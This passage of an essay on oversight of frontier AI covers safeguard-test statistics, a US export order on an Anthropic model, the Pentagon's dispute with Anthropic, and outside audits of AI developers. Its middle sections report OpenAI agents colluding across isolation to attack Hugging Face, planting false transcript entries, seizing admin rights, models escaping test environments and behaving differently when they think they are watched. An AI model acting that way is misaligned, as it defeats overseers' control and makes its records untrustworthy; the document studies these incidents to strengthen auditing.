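- the technique itself, and the software Amazon tried it on
- the same version of Fable 5 and its classifier, since Anthropic keeps adjusting them
- Anthropic's definition of a "case" and of "blocked", including how it counts partial answers
- permission to make repeated attempts without losing the account
- experts to judge whether the answers that got through were useful to an attacker

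The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a tester makes 299 independent attempts and the classifier blocks all of them. If the true blocking rate were only 99%, the chance of that result would be:

0.99^299 ≈ 0.05

It would take 299 attempts without a failure to support a claim of "over 99%" at the usual 95% confidence level, and ten would prove very little.

"Over 99%" also covers a wide range of risks if an attacker can keep trying. At a blocking rate of exactly 99%, someone making 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). At 99.9%, the chance would be about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, because the classifier may always miss one wording and always catch another, and Anthropic's monitoring might stop the attacker early. A determined attacker would probably also change the technique, and the figure doesn't measure how well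 the classifier blocks altered techniques.

Anthropic says the new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often, but gives no rate. A classifier that blocked every request would score 100%, so a fair test would count both the requests it wrongly allows and those it wrongly blocks. CAISI may have run such a test, but only CAISI, Anthropic and perhaps other officials would know.

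### The legal power, notice and review

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian technology that could help a foreign military. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but that the breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, says that extending the controls to AI models and access to them was also unprecedented.

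The law probably does not reach this far. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries but restricted foreigners from every country. He also cited a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The meaning of "export" is also a problem. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends the model a question and gets an answer without seeing its weights or code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and has said that potential access to technology isn't a release.

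Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained about this. The essay responds by comparing it to software, where giving a foreigner a finished program does not count as this kind of export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code. That is a persuasive objection to controlling ordinary use, but it is much weaker for employees who handle the weights, because the weights are the technology itself.

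The order gave Anthropic no useful advance notice. Even members of Congress had trouble learning what had happened. In a letter to the department dated 18 June, posted by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they relied on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts to work out what kind of order it was.

Anthropic could apply for licences. It could probably also appeal, because the export rules give a company harmed by a BIS action 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. The action normally stays in force during the appeal. The Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, reports to Lutnick, who had signed the letter, so the review would hardly have been independent.

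Courts can review such an order only on narrow grounds. Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as unreasonable or badly explained. A company can still argue that the order violates the Constitution or that Commerce clearly exceeded its powers. The second argument rarely succeeds. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend Commerce's blacklisting of a Chinese textile company that had made this argument. To win on that argument, Anthropic would have needed to show that Commerce's reading of "export" was plainly wrong, which is harder than showing that another reading is better.

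On 23 June, another company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government over the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. If a judge agrees, the question of whether using a model counts as an export will stay open until the next such order.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When the letter arrived, Anthropic was already suing the Department of War. The department had used Claude since 2024, but Anthropic refused contract terms allowing Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly told his department to designate the company a "supply-chain risk", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The label lets the department exclude a company's products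 from its own contracts and from the work contractors do for it.

Here too, the company had to respond before it had seen the full reasons. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March and sued on 9 March. The written determination was dated 3 March, but the company did not receive it until 19 March, according to its court filing (Anthropic, 2026).

Hegseth had used two separate laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in late August and permanently blocked the designation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

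The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The outcome differs from the California case partly because the laws are worded differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covers "any person". The majority therefore didn't require hostile intent. It also excused the department for skipping procedures the law requires before an exclusion, calling this a harmless error.

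Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required malicious intent too.

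The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the department had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it had reacted only to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. On either account, the department labelled its supplier a security risk after a disagreement over how the military could use Claude.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. Based on three earlier cases, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing,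 but it had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. Until the court acts, the designation it upheld remains in force.

Under the NSA's test, the agency's director decides whether Anthropic's next model is covered. The director works under the secretary who labelled the company a risk, and Anthropic could not check whether the director held it to the same threshold as its rivals.

The June restriction came from a different department, and neither ruling addresses Commerce's motives. Just Security noted that the supply-chain dispute had led some people to speculate that the government was targeting Anthropic, but retaliation seems less likely than a hurried response to Amazon's report. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reports, and OpenAI complained that the government's reviews of the model were not sustainable. OpenAI got a request while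 Anthropic got an order with penalties, but that may be because Fable 5 was already on general release and GPT-5.6 was not. Commerce also lifted its controls within three weeks, while the Department of War was still fighting Anthropic in court. Commerce could have reduced the suspicion by publishing its reasons, even with the technical details removed.

### The government's answer

Defending the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, Kessler said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that CAISI, in another part of the department, handles assessments, and that the government makes "its own independent assessments" of frontier models.

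This answer has some substance, because CAISI did test Anthropic's safeguards. But Kessler did not say what CAISI had found before 12 June, or whether its findings supported a recall. That omission matters more because Transformer reported that CAISI's earlier test of an Anthropic model had little influence on the decision.

Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but he said that an "is informed" letter does not need their approval. Commerce can therefore act within hours, which would be valuable if a bypass really were helping attackers. Keeping the reasons private is harder to justify once the emergency has passed. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies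 instead of rules that apply to everyone.

Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models and pointed to the June executive order as the current framework. The order's section on testing does not authorise a licensing requirement, but within days Commerce had imposed one on Anthropic under a different law.

Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the framework was voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers who stay outside the order's procedure now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict who gets their models. Harrow could still decline to submit Harrow-4 to the NSA, but it would risk Commerce restricting the model after launch with an hour or two's warning. Submitting the model might not prevent that, since the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic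 released it.

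## How an outside auditor checks a developer's conduct

A compliance audit checks whether a developer has kept its own promises, which neither the NSA's test nor Commerce's order to Anthropic could show. The auditor spends less time attacking the model than reading the company's records and checking whether they are true. AI has no agreed standard for these audits, but in January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led a detailed proposal for one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

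### Following one promise

Harrow's published policy says that it will not release a model before the model has passed the safeguard test. An auditor can't check that sentence as it stands. "Release" might mean the public launch or the first customer's first query. "A model" might mean Harrow-3 in general or the exact version, with the exact filters, that customers received. Harrow could also pick the pass mark after seeing the score. The auditor therefore begins by turning the promise into a criterion that two people could apply separately and get the same answer:

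Nobody outside Harrow could use any version of a model until that version, tested with the same filters, had met a pass mark Harrow set beforehand.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. If Harrow's promise had depended on the NSA's classified test, an auditor without a clearance could have checked the dates but not the result.

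The auditor then chooses a period, say January to June, and lists the evidence. Harrow released 240 versions to customers in those six months, most of them small updates.

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| A digital fingerprint of each version | Whether customers got the version that Harrow tested |
| Deployment and access logs | When outsiders could first use each version |
| Test results and transcripts | Whether the version met the pass mark |
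| Approvals | Who allowed the release, when, and what they knew |
| Interviews | Exceptions, pressure to hurry, and anything the files leave out |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file of model weights. Changing even one weight changes the code. The auditor can compare the code in the test record with the code in the deployment log without seeing the weights. Harrow has to record its filters in the same way, since a model that passed with strong filters might reach customers with weak ones.

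The auditor should start from the versions that customers used and look for a test of each one. An auditor who started from Harrow's list of tests would miss any version Harrow had never tested.

A short program can compare the dates for all 240 versions. Deciding whether each pass was deserved takes longer, because an expert has to read the transcripts, so the auditor reads a sample. Suppose 12 of the 240 passes were undeserved. The chance that a random sample of 40 includes at least one of them is:

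1 − C(228, 40) / C(240, 40) ≈ 0.89

If only three passes were undeserved, the chance falls to about 42%, and the auditor would have to read 151 cases to raise it to 95%. Random sampling is good at finding common faults but often misses rare ones, so the auditor should also read every case that looks risky, such as a score just above the pass mark or a test that Harrow repeated until the model passed.

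Harrow's own staff keep most of these records and could change them, so the auditor compares them with records that Harrow can't easily alter. Customers have copies of their invoices, a cloud provider has its own logs, and an outside testing firm has its own copy of the results. According to Harrow's deployment log, customers first got Harrow-3 on 14 May, two days after it passed testing. But three customers' invoices show that they were using it on 2 May. When the auditor asks why, Harrow's sales staff explain that they gave favoured customers early access through a separate system, which the log doesn't cover. The auditor has now found one broken promise and has reason to doubt the log, and must check who else used the separate system.

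Finally, the auditor writes an opinion. Financial auditors distinguish "reasonable assurance", a positive conclusion backed by a lot of evidence, from "limited assurance", which means only that they found nothing wrong in a lighter review. Harrow's auditor might write:

> Harrow broke its commitment for one of the 240 versions it released between January and June. Three customers could use Harrow-3 for ten days before it passed the test. We have reasonable assurance that the other 239 each had a recorded pass before release. We reread the evidence for 40 randomly chosen passes and found them all sound, so we are 95% confident that fewer than 16 of the 240 were unsound. We did not examine Harrow's own use of its models, or whether the test was hard enough.

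Harrow should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors, but it should not be able to change the conclusion. If it had refused to hand over the invoices, the auditor would have had to say so and might have been unable to give an opinion. Brundage and colleagues add that an opinion should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. The opinion on Harrow would therefore lapse if the company adopted a new release system.

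The last sentence of the opinion matters because a company with an easy test can keep this promise perfectly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures instead of only confirming those the company selected, which would let Harrow's auditor judge the test as well.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they accept less without checking and examine the whole organisation, including models that only staff use. The right-hand columns of this table apply the scheme to Harrow's promise.

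| Level | Basis | Could support | Could not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from Harrow | "Harrow's records show that Harrow-3 passed first" | That the records are complete |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on Harrow's statements | "Harrow kept its promise, with one exception, across its products" | That nobody forged or hid evidence |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions, and the full range of systems and processes | The same conclusion with much less room for error | That serious deception is impossible |
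| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception | "Harrow did not deceive us about anything that matters" | That its models will never cause harm |

The audit of Harrow-3 would be at about AAL-2, because the auditor used customers' invoices and interviewed staff. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no auditor can currently rule out having been deceived by a determined developer.

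Higher levels of assurance require more access, which might include the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, minutes of decisions and conversations with staff. The company can show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. But access alone doesn't produce assurance. An auditor with on-site access to the company's systems who reads only what managers suggest may learn less than one who chooses 40 files at random.

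Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing. The paper still states plainly what auditors can't yet do.

An evaluation from June shows what outsiders commonly received at the time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before its release. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without safeguards, and to the model's raw reasoning. It also answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. The arrangement was for testing capabilities, and nothing in it would have let METR discover when customers first got the model.

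### Outside investigators at OpenAI

OpenAI gave outsiders much more access after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. The two conducted a joint review. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, is unusually open about their methods, so the review is a good test of what an invited investigator can do.

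Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. It listed seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercise they were doing had encouraged them. OpenAI requested the last question and chose the dates to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It didn't pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

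The outside auditors planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, after they raised problems with the data. They saw more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it.

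The second and third visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack. For the last visit it provided 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To find out what was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, though some transcripts had gaps. Harrow's auditor uses the same method to trace customers' versions back to tests.

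METR's investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. But they could not answer every question the agreement allowed them to ask. Three people working for six days had to cover about 72 transcripts per person per day, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes they sometimes didn't notice for a while. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attacking agents, and METR couldn't rule out that some of the reading agents had misled it on purpose.

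The records had a similar weakness. Over 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that the agents had inserted. Those that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI had also said that agents gained administrator rights over the system holding the messages by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied them. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. Auditors usually worry that staff will alter the evidence, but here the models might have done so. An auditor of Harrow therefore needs logs that neither its engineers nor Harrow-4 can change.

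The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, or whether the company's planned repairs would help. The Decoder reports that METR had recommended examining the causes and the repairs in a full investigation, which could take weeks or months. The investigators also did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and described the incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The August review can neither support nor refute that allegation.

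OpenAI had considerable control over what the investigators published. Under terms agreed at the start, they could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. The investigators had included over 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning in a private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details about how the main model had been trained and used. The public report opens with a statement that, except where the text says so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. That statement is valuable because readers can't see what was removed.

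The investigators also admitted that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their findings, but even honest auditors face this pressure when they depend on invitations.

The review worked well as an incident investigation. In four weeks, people outside OpenAI gave the public a detailed account of the incident, and OpenAI supplied better data when they asked for it. But the review was not a compliance audit, because nobody asked whether OpenAI had followed its own rules.

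### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers. At Anthropic, the evaluators would get about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. At the end of the month both companies signed the White House accord.

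An auditor who tests only the finished model can't see what happened inside the company before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on how the company monitors and controls its models.

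Anthropic started with Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays and already does business with. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun work with "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six of them have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the risk teams. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings. METR can object publicly to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material.

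Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the first, they study a narrow question and need approval to publish. In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator known to have it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each looks at a different part of the company's work on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend).

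| Evaluator and company | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Six people, who can publish without approval |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
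| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

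Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. The evaluators' terms support his argument. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and any requests for more access. Transluce may not publish anything about models OpenAI uses only internally, although its full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised.

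Apollo's rule on interviews could also cause trouble, because it gives the developer a say over publishing the kind of fact that interviews are best at uncovering. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's announcement, which says that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer at Harrow tells an evaluator that managers skipped a test, and the files don't mention it. If Harrow refuses to confirm this, the evaluator can report the refusal but not the missed test. The rule does protect readers from gossip, and an auditor should look for a second source anyway.

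Anthropic and OpenAI have still conceded more than they had offered before. Reuters had reported days earlier that both were seeking significant control over publication, and then that Anthropic had become more flexible. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

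None of the four OpenAI projects is a compliance audit like the one Harrow had. Some come close. Apollo, for example, will examine the claim that models have not tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use. METR's brief at Anthropic is wider and includes the company's practices, so METR could choose to compare them with Anthropic's published commitments. That comparison would probably be the best available test of whether employee-like access supports an AAL-2 opinion.

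### Objections to outside audits

The clearest practical problem is the shortage of auditors. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. METR alone is working inside Anthropic and has two assessments planned at OpenAI. It is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models escaped from test environments, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said large banks, by contrast, have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate.

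Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he says an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand.

Krell and Chiodo are right about auditing a whole company, but a narrower question needs far fewer people. Two or three competent auditors could probably check Harrow's 240 release dates in a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations with different skills form consortia, that the field set up a programme to accredit auditors, and that auditors automate what they can. In the August review, AI agents made it possible to read the transcripts at all but made the conclusions less certain. Accreditation would take time, and a rushed programme might approve people who can't do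 the work.

Testing methods also lag behind the models. According to Krywko, Transluce found in August that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of an AI company. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Separately, METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

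This objection is much stronger against capability and safeguard tests than against audits of conduct, because records such as invoices don't change when someone reads them. Harrow promised that its models would pass a test. If Harrow-4 behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, Harrow can keep that promise and still release a dangerous model. Chiodo wants auditors to sample what a model does when it doesn't expect to be observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling doesn't let auditors anticipate problems. Auditors probably need to do both, and an embedded evaluator who can read records of a model's everyday work is in a better position to do the sampling.

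Developers worry more about leaks. The information an evaluator needs to judge a risk may also be a valuable trade secret, and METR's staff now work with two direct competitors. Secure rooms, company computers and waiting periods before evaluators change jobs reduce the risk of leaks but don't eliminate it. Financial auditors have long handled the secrets of competing clients, but a stolen training method may be harder to trace than a stolen sales forecast.

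Precautions against leaks can damage an audit too. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less from interviews if staff think they could lose their jobs for talking. Harrow could reduce that fear by putting in writing which evaluators its staff may speak to, what they may discuss, and a promise that no manager will ask what they said.

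The most serious objection is that a weak audit can be worse than none if it falsely reassures people. Evaluators who share an office with the people they are judging may become reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called Amodei's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo agrees, although he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. Rotating the evaluators, as bank supervisors do, would let them keep talking to staff while making friendships matter less.

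Readers can also misunderstand honest work. ITPro reports that OpenAI described its four evaluators as having "deep access", while Transluce published a list of what it can't see or say. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a customer who reads only the first will expect too much. Transluce has promised to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That helps people who read the report, but to reach everyone else, an auditor has to state the limits in the same sentence as the conclusion. Otherwise Harrow could advertise that it "passed an independent audit" when the auditor checked only its release dates.

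## Who appoints and pays the auditor

Harrow chose and paid the auditor who discovered its early release. If the company disliked the finding, it could hire somebody else the next year, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the work a reason to be lenient. Outsiders rarely know what an honest audit would have found, so they cannot easily tell how much this incentive distorts audits. A trial in western India measured the effect.

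### A trial with pollution auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

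The system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

The audits were still poor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review.

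The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

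Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59%. The auditors had put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the back-checks found 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%.

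Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come simply from more honest firms joining the trial.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new rules, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the reduction came from a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because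 the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The trial can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the plants received them all together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but their timing wasn't random. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with back-checks.

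### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The conflict of interest is the same, though, and it could be worse in AI because there are so few clients. An audit firm that works for three frontier developers might lose a third of its income if Harrow left. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that found a similar effect in credit ratings. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

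Certifying and rotating auditors may still be worthwhile, but in Gujarat these safeguards did not stop auditors from reporting what their clients wanted.

Back-checks would work well for audits of records. Harrow's auditor reread the evidence for 40 passes, and a second auditor could reread eight of those, chosen at random. If the first auditor had wrongly accepted ten of the 40, the chance that the second would find at least one of them is:

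1 − C(30, 8) / C(40, 8) ≈ 0.92

If the first auditor had wrongly accepted only two, the chance of detection falls to about 36%. A back-check of this size would usually expose a habitually careless auditor but miss one who had been dishonest once or twice.

Judgements are harder to back-check than measurements. Two engineers who measure the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers, but two experts can honestly disagree about whether Harrow's safeguard test was hard enough. Paying auditors to agree with a second opinion might teach them to give the conventional answer. Random assignment is also harder, because only a handful of groups can audit a frontier developer and they have different specialities, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all do the same measurements.

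The plants in Gujarat also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the trial. A developer that faces no penalty might not change anything in response to an honest report.

### The White House accord

The table compares Gujarat's old system with three arrangements for AI.

| | Gujarat before the trial | The accord | California's SB 53 | The EU's AI Act |
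|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The plant | The company | The company, if it uses one | The EU's AI Office |
| Who pays | The plant | The company | The company | The EU |
| Criteria | Legal pollution limits | The company's own controls | The company's published framework | The Act |
| Who gets the findings | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the company's board | The public, in summary | The AI Office |
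| What can follow a failure | A fine or closure | The committee has the problem fixed | A fine of up to $1 million per violation | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover (or €15 million, if higher), or withdrawal of the model |

On most of these questions, the accord is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the trial. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, and bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator". An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed. Microsoft, which has a testing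 agreement with CAISI, did not.

The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose Harrow's control is a weekly scan of 1% of its agents' actions. The auditor confirms that the scan ran every week and found what it should have found. That conclusion would still be correct if an agent attacked another company's network during the 99% of actions that the scan skipped. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

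The board committee could make the auditor more independent of management by appointing it. Since 2002, US law has required the independent directors on a listed company's audit committee to appoint, pay and oversee its financial auditor. Under the accord, the board committee receives the auditor's reports, but the accord does not specify who appoints the auditor. Giving the board committee that power would be easy, though it would help less at a company that one person controls. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace its directors.

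Companies that break the accord face no penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Critics quoted in WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) doubted that self-policing would be enough, and one, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called for regulation and legal liability instead. WBOI also reports that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had committed to it before.

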